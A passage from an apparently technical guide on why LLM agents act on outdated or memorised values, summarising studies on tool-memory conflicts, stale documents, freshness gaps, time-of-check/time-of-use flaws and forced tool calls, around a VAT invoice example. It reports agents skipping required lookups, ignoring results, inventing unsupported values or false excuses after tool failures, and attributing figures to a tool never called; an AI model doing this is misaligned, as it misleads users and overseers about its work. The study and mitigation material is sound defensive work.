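- Nobody has updated the table since 2024, so the lookup returns 22% and the model accepts it.

Telling the model to trust the record helps with the first error but makes the fourth more likely, so no single instruction fixes all four.

### Conflicts between memory and a tool

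A context-memory conflict is a disagreement between the text or data given to a model and what it learned in training. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* calls this a "tool-memory conflict" when the information comes from a tool, and treats it as a separate kind of conflict. But the harness passes tool results to the model as text, so a tool-memory conflict is also a context-memory conflict.

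The study asked seven models each question twice, once with an instruction to use only memory and once with an instruction to use only tools. It counted a conflict whenever the two answers differed. The rates were 14.1% for GPT-4o, 15.3% for DeepSeek-V3, 15.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 26.9% for Qwen2.5 72B. The three smaller models ranged from 48.6% to 83.2%. (The paper's text gives an average of 49.8%, but the seven published rates average about 40%.)

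The models then had to resolve the conflicts between the tool's answers and their own memory. GPT-4o still ended with a wrong answer 41.9% of the time when only the tool had been right, and 41.7% of the time when only its memory had been right. It was therefore not much better than chance at picking the right source. A warning about possible misinformation reduced conflicts by at most 4.3 percentage points. Adding retrieved documents worked better, reducing them by 1.9 to 19.7 points.

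These figures do not apply to tax rates or bookings. The questions came from mathematics problems and exams, whose answers do not change, and the tools were often wrong. For Qwen2.5 72B, memory alone was right on 11.6% of all questions and the tool alone on 8.3%.

### How the task changes the effect of a conflict

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the conflicting information the same and varied the task. They tested GPT-5.2 and five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They first established what each model believed, accepting an answer only if the model gave it consistently across rephrased questions and rejected the alternative. They then wrote passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly.

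Contradictions between a passage and a model's belief had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence from the passage. But every model did worse with contradicting passages when it had to answer a question using only the passage. GPT-5.2 had the largest gap, scoring about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its belief.

GPT-5.2 had even more trouble ignoring a passage. When told to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one, which is what an outdated tax rate would be.

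This suggests having the agent copy the rate from the record before it judges the invoice in a validation step, since conflicts disturb copying least. The agent can still reach the wrong verdict after copying the rate correctly. The models that Li, Krishnan and Padman tested answered factual questions about edited customer records correctly but often still chose the old action.

### Why earlier studies reached opposite conclusions

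Researchers have disagreed about whether models follow a document that contradicts them. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, starts from two such results. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent passages arguing for a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is that studies of this kind mix three situations:

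- The model sees only a document and a question. It usually follows the document, and the document's coherence matters most.
- The model has already given its own answer when the document arrives. How well it knows the fact then matters most.
- The prompt tells the model which source to use, and this outweighs everything else.

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film, and added one sentence with a false answer to each question. The table shows how often each model adopted that answer. The last column covers only 100 of the questions.

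| Model | Document alone | After answering, obscure facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer essentially every time. DeepSeek's low figures after answering are partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of those replies took neither side. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many of the answers they abandoned were already wrong.

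The experiment gives good evidence that a prior answer and the wording of the task both matter, because the questions and false sentences stayed the same. It gives much less support for the explanation of the original disagreement. Both earlier studies belong to the first situation, so the explanation there rests on the coherence of the passages, which Jeripity Venkata did not vary. The paper also reports a 49-point difference between the two results, found by subtracting 47% from 96%, but 47% is the share of answers that models kept and 96% is the share that they changed. If models followed the document in all the remaining cases of the 2021 study, the comparable figure for that study is 53% and the difference is 43 points.

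A separate study of 31 models supports part of the explanation. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, replaced a bare false statement about a capital city with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The probability of the false answer rose in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points. A coherence effect of that size would explain less than half of the 43 points, and the earlier studies used different models.

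Other results from Fouilhé and colleagues do not fit the three situations. In 17 of the 31 models, answers about frequently mentioned countries were more resistant to the false statement, even though the models had seen only a document and a question. Llama 4 Maverick behaved the same way in the other study. Changing the question to an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course" shifted reliance on memory by as much as 95 points in Qwen3-14B, although that wording does not specify which source to use.

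A follow rate measured with one prompt therefore predicts behaviour with another poorly, so a developer needs to run the changed-record test with the exact prompt the agent will use. The results also suggest keeping the agent from answering before the lookup. An agent that first writes "the rate should be 22%, but I will check" is in the second situation, where well-known facts are hardest to override.

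### Updated documentation and the pull of old habits

Software documentation is a more practical case, because a model may have to change how it does something as well as which fact it reports. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to functions in popular Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023. They asked 11 models with earlier cutoffs to write a short program using each changed function. The models, all since superseded, were GPT-4o mini and versions of DeepSeek-Coder, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-R1.

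Each prompt described the change, and some also included the function's full documentation. The researchers then tried two additions, asking the model to reason before writing the code and asking it to check its code against the documentation afterwards.

| What the prompt contained | Used the change at least partly | Ran successfully, among those | Used the change and ran, among all programs |
|---|---|---|---|
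| Description only | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Description and documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning first | 94% | 68% | 60% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

The first two columns of figures give each model and type of change equal weight, while the last pools the paper's counts. Reasoning alone added little. The self-check helped more, probably because it gave the model a second chance to compare its code with the documentation. Even in the best setup, a third of the programs failed.

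In 42% of the cases where a model did not adopt the change at all, it ignored the supplied information completely. In another 16%, it used the old function. GPT-4o mini, for example, received documentation for the new function "numpy.unique_values" but wrote code with the older "numpy.unique". Models had more trouble with changes to a function's parameters than with replacements of a whole function, perhaps because they fall back on the usage they learned when the function's name stays the same.

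Some failures had causes other than a conflict with training knowledge. In the best setup, 48% of the programs that adopted the change but did not run failed because of syntax errors and other problems unrelated to the change. Some of the replacement functions were older than the models' training cutoffs, so they may already have been in the training data.

### Skipped calls, ignored results and invented data

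A wrong final answer does not reveal whether the model skipped the lookup or made it and disregarded the result. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, separates these errors with 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For each one, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model is likely to have memorised. A model "skips" if it makes no valid call, "ignores" if it calls the tool but does not use the returned value, and "fabricates" if it adds structured data that the tool did not return. The results for eight of the 19 models were:

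| Model | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Used the tool correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 18.6% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 62.6% |
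| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 47.3% |

For most models, skipped calls were by far the larger problem, so ensuring that the lookup happens would remove most of these errors, but not all. When they called the tool, GPT-5.4 Mini ignored the result about 6% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B ignored it 38% of the time.

Models also ignored results more often in finance than in cybersecurity, with median rates of 12.2% and 0.7% under the stricter, rule-based scoring. This may be because models recall plausible memorised figures for share prices and company values, but Soni cautions that the choice of false values could also explain the gap.

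Two other models made no clean tool calls, yet some of their answers credited a tool for plausible figures. Only the harness's log shows that no lookup took place.

Soni's labels combine fixed rules with the verdicts of two language models, and those verdicts may be unreliable. Sun, Bai and Dredze found that a model's own knowledge can bias its marking when it acts as a judge. In their example, GPT-4o rejected an answer that matched the supplied text because the text was medically wrong. Soni's tasks were also single questions with simulated tools, so the rates may differ in longer work.

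### When the lookup returns nothing usable

Fabrication was rare in ToolFailBench partly because the tool always returned a usable value. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) interfered with four stages of tool use in seven models: the user's request, the tool's interface, the running environment and the returned output. Disturbances to the returned output did the most damage.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, examined the extreme case, in which the tool never returns what the model needs. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values such as an account balance and supplied an unusable result every time. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either presented a value that the result did not support or gave a false reason for not answering. The rate depended mostly on whether the result announced the failure:

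| What the tool returned | Unsupported values and false excuses |
|---|---|
| An error or timeout message | 0% |
| "OK", with the value blacked out | 45.3% |
| "OK", with a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with an outdated or unavailable value | 18.6% |
| "OK", without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "OK", with no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt reduced the overall rate to 0.87%. The sentence required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. That line gives the model an explicit way to report a failure, and the harness can read it too. Sethi and colleagues inspected nine agent frameworks, and none included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

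### The right record beside similar ones

A model can get an answer wrong even when the result contains the correct value, if the result also contains near-identical entries. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test in which the AI company Seekr asked two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. Given only the right statement, Llama 3.3 70B answered 95% correctly and Qwen2.5 72B answered 92.5% correctly. When Seekr added statements from other years, Llama's accuracy fell to 85% and Qwen's to 87.5%, although the right statement was still there.

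These drops amount to only eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so their exact size is uncertain. Choosing the wrong statement did far more harm. When the system had to search all the statements, the models got only 37.1% and 30.4% of their answers right.

An Estonian rate table has the same structure, with nearly identical rows that differ in their dates. A model given the whole table has to choose a row and can confuse one with another, which a lookup prevents if it takes the time of supply and returns only one row.

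### Outdated documents that override correct answers

The errors discussed so far mostly occur when a model does not follow a good record. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied the opposite error, in which a model that would otherwise give the current answer gives an outdated one after reading an old document. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance had changed, including some from US law, where the Supreme Court ended a forty-year doctrine of deference to federal agencies in 2024. They counted an error only if the model had answered correctly without the document.

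The table shows how often one outdated document turned a correct answer into a wrong one:

| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

The prompt behind these figures labelled the old document "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge. With a neutral label and no such instruction, the two smaller models still abandoned 30% (Llama) and 37% (Qwen) of their correct medical answers. Adding only the instruction to follow the document raised these rates to 66% and 75%. In a separate test, GPT-5.5, a newer model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

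Lookups are useful because of this same readiness to follow documents. When Ahmed and colleagues supplied the current medical document instead of an outdated one, models corrected 97% to 100% of the questions they had previously got wrong. But the models followed both kinds of document and could not reliably tell which one still applied. When asked directly, a Llama model correctly labelled all 87 outdated medical recommendations as superseded, but also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones.

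Stating when guidance stopped applying worked much better than giving only its publication date. In 50 cases, the researchers kept the old document unchanged and dated the question either before or after the guidance lapsed. A model that used the document properly would give the old answer before the lapse and the new one after it. When the prompt gave only the publication date and the question date, the share of old answers fell after the lapse by 12 points for Qwen2.5 72B and 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B. When a small table in the prompt showed when the guidance had stopped applying, the share fell by 100 points for both. With the same table, it fell by only 42 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 28 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

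Ranking newer documents higher also helped modestly. It reduced these errors by 4.6 to 10 points when the dates were accurate, but could favour the outdated document when the dates were wrong.

### What a lookup should return

The single line "24%" would have been enough for the August invoice if everything else had gone well. To expose the errors described above, the result needs more fields. For the imaginary rate table, it could look like this:

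| Field | Value returned | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Found | A failed or empty lookup |
| Identifier | Estonia, VAT, standard rate | An entry for another country or tax category |
| Value | 24% | A model that still answers 22% |
| Effective dates | From 1 July 2025, no end date | A rate that did not apply on the day |
| Version | Rate table, edition 12 | An old copy of the table |

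The harness can compare the returned identifier with the one in the request. It can also check that the time of supply, d, satisfies

start date ≤ d ≤ end date,

where a missing end date sets no upper limit. For 14 August 2025, the 24% row passes, and a 22% row that ended on 30 June 2025 fails. If the agent also has to state which entry it used and what value it read there, the harness can compare both with the result. This catches a model that kept its memorised rate or chose the wrong row. It can also reject any extra field in a structured answer that the lookup did not return, such as an expiry date.

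Effective dates don't always show that a record is outdated. A copy of the table made before Estonia announced the change would list 22% from 1 January 2024 with no end date, so a check for August 2025 would wrongly accept that rate. The harness can catch this by checking the version number, provided it can find out which edition is the newest. The safe age of a copy depends on how quickly the record changes.

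If the newest edition contains a typing error, every field will look right and the check will pass. Finding the error requires an independent source or a person who knows what the rate should be.

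## How recent a record has to be

An agent can read the newest edition of a rate table and still act on the wrong value. The record may change before the agent acts, or the newest row may not apply to the case at hand. Four times determine whether a reading is recent enough:

- **Verification:** when the agent, or the system that supplies its data, last read the value from the record.
- **Decision:** when the agent reaches its verdict.
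- **Action:** when the agent or another system carries out the verdict, for example by paying the invoice.
- **Rule date:** the date whose rules govern the case. For VAT this is the time of supply.

### The newest rate on an older invoice

Suppose an Estonian supplier dispatched goods on 20 June 2025 and the buyer pays on 27 August. The buyer's agent reads the rate table on 20 August and reaches its verdict a minute later. The newest rate in the table is 24%, but the correct rate is 22% because the time of supply was in June. An agent that applies the newest rate will reject a valid invoice, even though its reading is only a minute old. A two-month-old copy of the table, made on 21 June, would have given the right rate.

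When the rule date is in the past, the age of the copy matters only if somebody later corrects the record or changes the law retroactively. When the rule date is in the future, the current rate may no longer apply by then. An agent pricing an order in June for dispatch in July needed the 24% rate already in the published law, although the rate in force that day was 22%. In both cases, the agent should request the rate for the rule date, not the latest one.

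### The freshness gap and the execution gap

Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, divide the age of a reading at the moment of action into two parts:

age at action = (decision − verification) + (action − decision).

A lookup just before the decision nearly eliminates the first part, the freshness gap. The second part, the execution gap, depends on the task and may last milliseconds for an automatic payment or days for a purchase that a manager has to approve.

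If a fact changes at a constant average rate λ, the probability that it stays the same for a time τ is e^(−λτ), as in the earlier calculation for training knowledge. Write F for the freshness gap and Δ for the execution gap. The probability that the value still holds at the moment of action is then

e^(−λF) × e^(−λΔ).

The first factor is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when F is zero. So even with a perfect lookup at the moment of decision, the probability is at most e^(−λΔ), which Merimi and colleagues call the freshness ceiling.

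Take a hotel price that changes once every two days on average, so that λ is 0.5 per day. An agent reads the price, proposes a booking some time later, and then waits for approval:

| Freshness gap | Execution gap | Probability that the price still holds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12 hours | 69% |
| None | 12 hours | 78% |
| 6 hours | 1 hour | 86% |
| None | 1 hour | 98% |

Removing the freshness gap raises the probability from 69% to 78%. A better lookup at that point cannot raise it further, but faster approval would help more.

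The ceiling is lower when an action depends on several facts. If the facts change independently, their rates add, and the ceiling becomes e^(−Δ × Σλ). If the room's availability changes as often as its price, the chance that both are still correct after 12 hours is e^(−0.5), or 61%.

The same formula can be turned around to answer the question of how recent a record has to be. For the value to hold with probability r, its age at the moment of action can be at most −ln(r)/λ. For r = 99%, this is about one hundredth of the average time between changes:

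| Average time between changes | Greatest age at action for 99% |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 days |
| 6 months | 44 hours |
| 1 day | 14 minutes |
| 1 minute | 0.6 seconds |

An agent that takes ten seconds to plan its next step cannot meet the last limit, no matter how good its lookup is. The formula assumes a constant rate of change, but hotel prices can change several times in an hour before a holiday and then stay the same for a week.

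### When to repeat a lookup in a conversation

The harness can compare the age of a reading with such a limit. Otherwise, the model has to judge from the conversation whether an earlier result is still good enough. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests this judgement with TicToc, a dataset covering 76 scenarios, from slow-changing facts such as tax brackets to stock markets and train delays. In each conversation, the agent looks something up, some time passes, and the user asks a question that the earlier result would answer if it still held.

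The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, each with a different delay. The delays averaged three minutes, three days and three months for slow-changing facts, and three seconds, three minutes and three hours for the fastest-changing ones. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should call a tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions on which the judges were confident.

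A model's score is the average of how often it called a tool when people wanted a call and how often it answered directly when people wanted a direct answer. A model that always or never calls a tool scores 50%. The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without timestamps on the messages, and none scored above 65% with them. The models included o3, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3, all since superseded.

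Timestamps made most models call tools more often whether or not people wanted a call, without making them much better at telling when people wanted one. The models also made more calls in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, which suggests that they treated the number of messages as a sign of how much time had passed. When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright ("2 minutes passed"), most models did no better and the rest gained at most four points, so subtracting the timestamps was not the main difficulty. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces.

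A one-line reminder that time had passed had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most of the other models. Further training worked better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the response people preferred in each pair. They trained five open models with up to eight billion weights on 50 scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

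TicToc measures whether a model agrees with people's expectations about how fast things change, not whether the record has changed. Most people would probably reuse a tax rate that an agent looked up three days ago, and they would be wrong if the new rate had taken effect since then. A model could therefore score 100% and still approve the August invoice at 22%.

### Delivering later news to decisions already made

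Information published during the execution gap can still affect a decision in time if something connects it to that decision. In an example from Merimi and colleagues, an assistant chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40 the grid operator announces that work at a substation will cut the power from 19:50. The notice names only the substation, not the district it supplies or the restaurant there.

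The proposed remedy is a ledger of open decisions. When the model makes a decision, the system records the choice, the alternatives, the relevant times and background facts, including what the choice depends on. The model also writes three to eight "watch conditions", which describe events that would spoil the plan. Ordinary search software compares each new notice with the ledger and links it to the three decisions that match best. Shortly before a decision can no longer be changed, the model reads the notices linked to it and keeps or changes its choice.

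Let π be the share of decisions that should change and ρ the share of those that receive the decisive notice. Let S be how often the model switches after receiving it, L how often it switches without it, and K how often it keeps a decision that should stand. The overall accuracy is

A = (1 − π)K + π[ρS + (1 − ρ)L].

If π is 0.5, K is 0.9, ρ is 0.6, S is 1 and L is 0, accuracy is 75%. Delivering every decisive notice raises accuracy to 95%, but if the extra notices confuse the model enough to lower K to 0.4, accuracy drops to 70%.

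The hardest test had 128 decisions, half of which should change, and notices that often named the affected place indirectly:

| What the software compared notices with | Decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no later news) | None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 62.5% | 57.0% | 52.3% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
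| Text and all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Text and watch conditions | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| No comparison, every notice delivered | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The first row is the paper's test of the freshness ceiling, but its result follows from the experiment's design. Without later news, the system never calls the model again, so it keeps every first choice, including the half that should change. The experiment does not test the exponential formula.

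The other rows are more informative. Models switched in at least 90.6% of cases once the decisive notice arrived, so Claude's accuracy depended mostly on whether the notice was delivered. The two weaker models gained much less because they also abandoned good decisions. Both did so every time they learned of a disruption that would end before the planned activity began. When the disruption would only start afterwards, Ministral 8B still abandoned every decision and Qwen3-235B abandoned 69%. Claude kept them all. Each of these results comes from only 16 decisions per model.

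The weaker models therefore reacted to announced changes without checking when they took effect. Such a model could read in June that Estonia's VAT rate was going up to 24% and reject a June invoice that correctly used 22%. Software can compare the dates instead. In another test with 75 decisions, a rule that discarded notices of changes taking effect too late to apply raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%, though the difference could be due to chance.

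The places and notices are all deliberately fictional, so models can't answer from memory and the correct answer follows from stated facts. This also makes the percentages a poor guide to real use, where news is longer and less clear, and probably far fewer than half of an agent's decisions need to change. The ledger also treats every notice as true.

### When a record changes between check and use

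Security researchers call a flaw of this kind a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. In the classic case, a program checks whether a user may open a file and then opens it by name. An attacker who swaps the file between the two steps gets the program to open a file it never checked. The gap is much longer for an agent, because a model may spend seconds reasoning between its check and its action.

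*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of the problem in agents built on language models. Of the 66 tasks it examined in banking, travel, messaging and office work, 56 contained a possible vulnerability in which one tool call read something and a later call assumed it had not changed. Lilienthal and Hong identified these by reading the tasks, not by attacking an agent. Research on the subject then grew slowly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a review from July 2026, lists only two papers in this category.

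The second of those covers agents that operate a web browser. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them on nine constructed pages and five real websites. In one case, the user asks for a ticket if it costs no more than $600. The agent sees a price of $500, which rises to $700 while the agent plans. All ten agents failed this case and every other case in which a value such as a price or stock level changed. Three agents withstood changes to the page's layout because they select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen, but this doesn't help when only the price beside the button changes.

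An agent can act on an outdated record even when no attacker is involved. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) changed a clinic's location after the agent had seen it but before the agent confirmed a booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra, in two when it was given a reminder to check and a link to the source, and in 15 when it was shown the current location. In a second set of tasks, an insurance limit changed before the agent approved a claim. Opus 5 checked again unprompted and succeeded in all ten, while Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in one of ten without seeing the current policy and nine when shown it. The Sonnet result is weaker evidence because it was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Still, a developer who has seen a model recheck in one application cannot assume that it will in another.

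### Rechecking just before the action

The simplest remedy is to read the record again immediately before acting. The record can then go out of date only between that reading and the action. Jiang and colleagues added software to one agent that recorded changes to the page during planning and stopped the action if it found any. Without the software, each of the 14 cases went wrong in at least one of ten runs. A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference, but the software prevented every failure. The software shortened the gap between reading and acting from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds. It also stops the agent for harmless changes, such as a new advertisement.

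Lilienthal and Hong shortened the average gap between the check and the action from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds by combining two tools into one, so that the model no longer reasoned in between. Their other defences were less effective. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and an automatic detector found only 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. With all the defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

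### Making the check part of the write

A database can check a condition and make a change as one indivisible operation, leaving no gap in which the record could change. The harness sends a single command, such as "cancel booking 7 if it is still confirmed and refundable", instead of reading the booking and then cancelling it. If either condition is no longer true, the database changes nothing.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared several such methods on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They covered 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting a role, and timed another change to fall exactly between check and write. Some of these changes made the action unsafe, while others did not affect it. The percentages are shares of 3,520 attempts for each method:

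| Method | Unsafe writes | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% |
| Recheck, then write as a separate step | 45.5% | 0% |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 45.5% |
| Write only if the record's version number is the same | 0% | 36.4% |
| Write only if the necessary conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the record, check it, then write | 0% | 0% |

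A separate recheck did no better than no check, because the experiment placed every change in the gap between the recheck and the write. When changes arrived at random times, unsafe writes got through in at most 0.2% of attempts with a recheck and in up to 66% without any check. Rechecking therefore protects well against accidental changes but poorly against someone who can time a change to fall in that gap.

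The version-number method also failed when the model supplied the number. In a replay of proposals from three small models, 4.9% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. This happened because a model sometimes wrote a different number from the one it had seen, and the record had since reached that number. When the harness kept the number it had read itself, there were no unsafe writes.

Checking the conditions works only if the developer has listed all of them and the database has the data needed to check them. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their conditions did not cover, such as an expired approval, and the method missed all five. When the permission was stored in another system and the harness checked it before the write, 9.1% of attempts were unsafe. A lock keeps others from changing the record between the check and the write, but they have to wait until it is released, so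 it does not suit an action that needs a manager's approval the next day.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studies pauses of that length. In its example, an agent proposes an £80 refund under a limit of £100 and waits for approval. The refund is still permitted if the limit falls to £90, but the harness must block it if the limit falls to £50 or a colleague has already paid it. The paper's system records the conditions behind each pending action and rechecks only those that a change could affect. The final write still needs its own protection, and a version check on the order would miss a new limit stored in a separate policy record. The system made no errors in 210,000 runs, but these repeated only 15 cases with rules that the developers had written.

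### Expiry times and alerts

Many systems keep a copy of a tool's result, called a cache, and reuse it until it expires. The expiry time sets an upper limit on the freshness gap. If a fact changes once a day on average and the copy lasts an hour, the copy has a 4% chance of being outdated just before it expires, and about a 2% chance on average if reads are spread evenly over the hour.

*Tool Cache Agent* describes a system in which a language model chooses when cached copies expire. In a replay of 582 tool calls from an online shop, 35 returned wrong results, although most copies of data that could change expired after one hour. The agent's own actions, such as changing an order, had made the copies outdated within that hour. When the system also deleted the affected copies after each such action, six calls still returned wrong results, because a tool for changing an order also altered the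 customer's record and its inputs did not identify the customer. Deleting copies this way does not catch changes that other people make outside the agent's tools. In another test, the system shortened expiry times because memory was filling up and copies were rarely reused, not because the facts were changing faster. Developers who use a cache for validation should set the expiry time based on λ and how much harm an error would do.

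An agent that is alerted when a record changes doesn't have to wait for its copy to expire. But an alert can arrive late, get lost or fail to match the decision it affects, so Lyu and colleagues use alerts only as early warnings and read the required values again before every action. Alerts are still useful because the final check may come too late. A check at 20:30 would only show that the restaurant has no power, while an alert at 18:40 leaves time to choose another.

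The choice also depends on who runs the record. A company can put conditions into writes to its own database. An agent buying from somebody else's website usually cannot do this unless the seller accepts an instruction such as "buy only if the price is still $500". Otherwise, it has to recheck the price and accept a short gap between the check and the purchase. Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone or made conditional on a database record. *Atomix* (2026) describes software that delays such actions until the rest of the task has settled. None of this is necessary for the June invoice, because the rate for 20 June is unlikely to change between the check and the payment.

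## Making the agent perform the lookup

A final check before payment only helps if the agent carries it out. Developers can instruct the agent to do the lookup, use a setting that forces a tool call, or add a gate that searches the log of past tool calls before it lets an action run. All three leave the model to read the result and reach the verdict.

### Written instructions

An instruction changes the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so it can make a lookup likely but cannot guarantee one, and its effect depends on its wording. For example, *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial for Anthropic's models, gives Claude Haiku 5.5 a search tool and tells it to "Only search the web for queries that you can not confidently answer". The model names the winner of the 2022 Super Bowl from memory and searches for the winner of the most recent one. This instruction suits general questions,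 but in a validation step it would make the lookup depend on the model's confidence, and models are often confident about outdated facts.

The VAT agent needs an instruction with no such exception, for example "Before giving a verdict on any invoice, call the rate table with the supplier's country and the time of supply." Anthropic's *Define tools* also recommends that a tool's description say when to use the tool, and calls detailed descriptions the most important factor in how well models use tools.

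Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* describes that model as reliable at following explicit tool instructions, but gives no figure. Agents still break written procedures most often by skipping a required tool call, according to *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that checks agents' tool calls against such procedures. Skipped calls accounted for 58% of all failed checks, with at least 49% in every subject area and at least 51% for every model. These are shares of the failures, so they do not show how often agents skip required calls.

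If the model ignores the instruction, there may be nothing else to stop it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that some tools in customer-service benchmarks accept any well-formed request, including one to cancel a non-refundable booking. The cancellation goes through without an error, and the transcript looks normal.

### Settings that force a tool call

Model providers offer settings that take the decision to call a tool away from the model. The settings in Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Function calling* and Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* correspond closely:

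| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides | auto | auto | AUTO |
| The model must call at least one tool | any | required | ANY |
| The model must call a particular tool | tool | forced function | ANY, with one allowed name |
| The model cannot call tools | none | none | NONE |

Anthropic's software forces a tool call by writing the start of the model's reply, so the model can only continue with the call. This sets P(call) to 1. The model cannot begin with "The rate is valid", no matter how often Estonia's 22% rate appeared in its training data.

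Claude Fable 5 accepted forced calls, but several of Anthropic's newest models (Fable 5.1, Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) return an error. Anthropic explains that Fable 5.1 always reasons before it acts, and a forced call would skip that reasoning. The model would then work through the problem inside the tool call's arguments, which makes them worse. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* tells developers to leave the setting on "auto" and name the tool in the instructions. With these models, developers must therefore rely on a written instruction, and the harness has to check whether the call was made.

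Where forcing works, it guarantees that the model requests the tool. Google's ANY setting also guarantees that the arguments have the right format, and Anthropic and OpenAI offer a "strict" option for this. None of these settings guarantees that the arguments are correct. The VAT agent could make a well-formed request for the rate on 14 May instead of 14 August, or for Latvia instead of Estonia.

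Some forced calls bring in no outside information. In Albert's example, the model has to supply the tool with three scores for the mood of a tweet. Claude Haiku 5.5 calls it with 0.95, 0.02 and 0.03, which are its own estimates. A developer who forced a tool called "record_vat_verdict" would likewise get the model's opinion in a structured format. To make the model look up the rate, the developer has to force the tool that reads the rate table.

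OpenAI advises developers to have code fill in any argument whose value is already available. In its example, the refund tool has no field for the order number because the software adds it. The VAT harness could add the country and the time of supply in the same way, which would prevent requests for the wrong country or date as long as the harness has the correct details.

The timing of the lookup also matters. In another of Albert's examples, the model called the forced tool and a calculator in the same turn. An agent with a payment tool could likewise request the lookup and the payment together, before it has seen the rate. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a setting that limits the model to one call per turn. The harness should also force the call only when the lookup is due, because a model that must always call a tool can never give its final answer in text.

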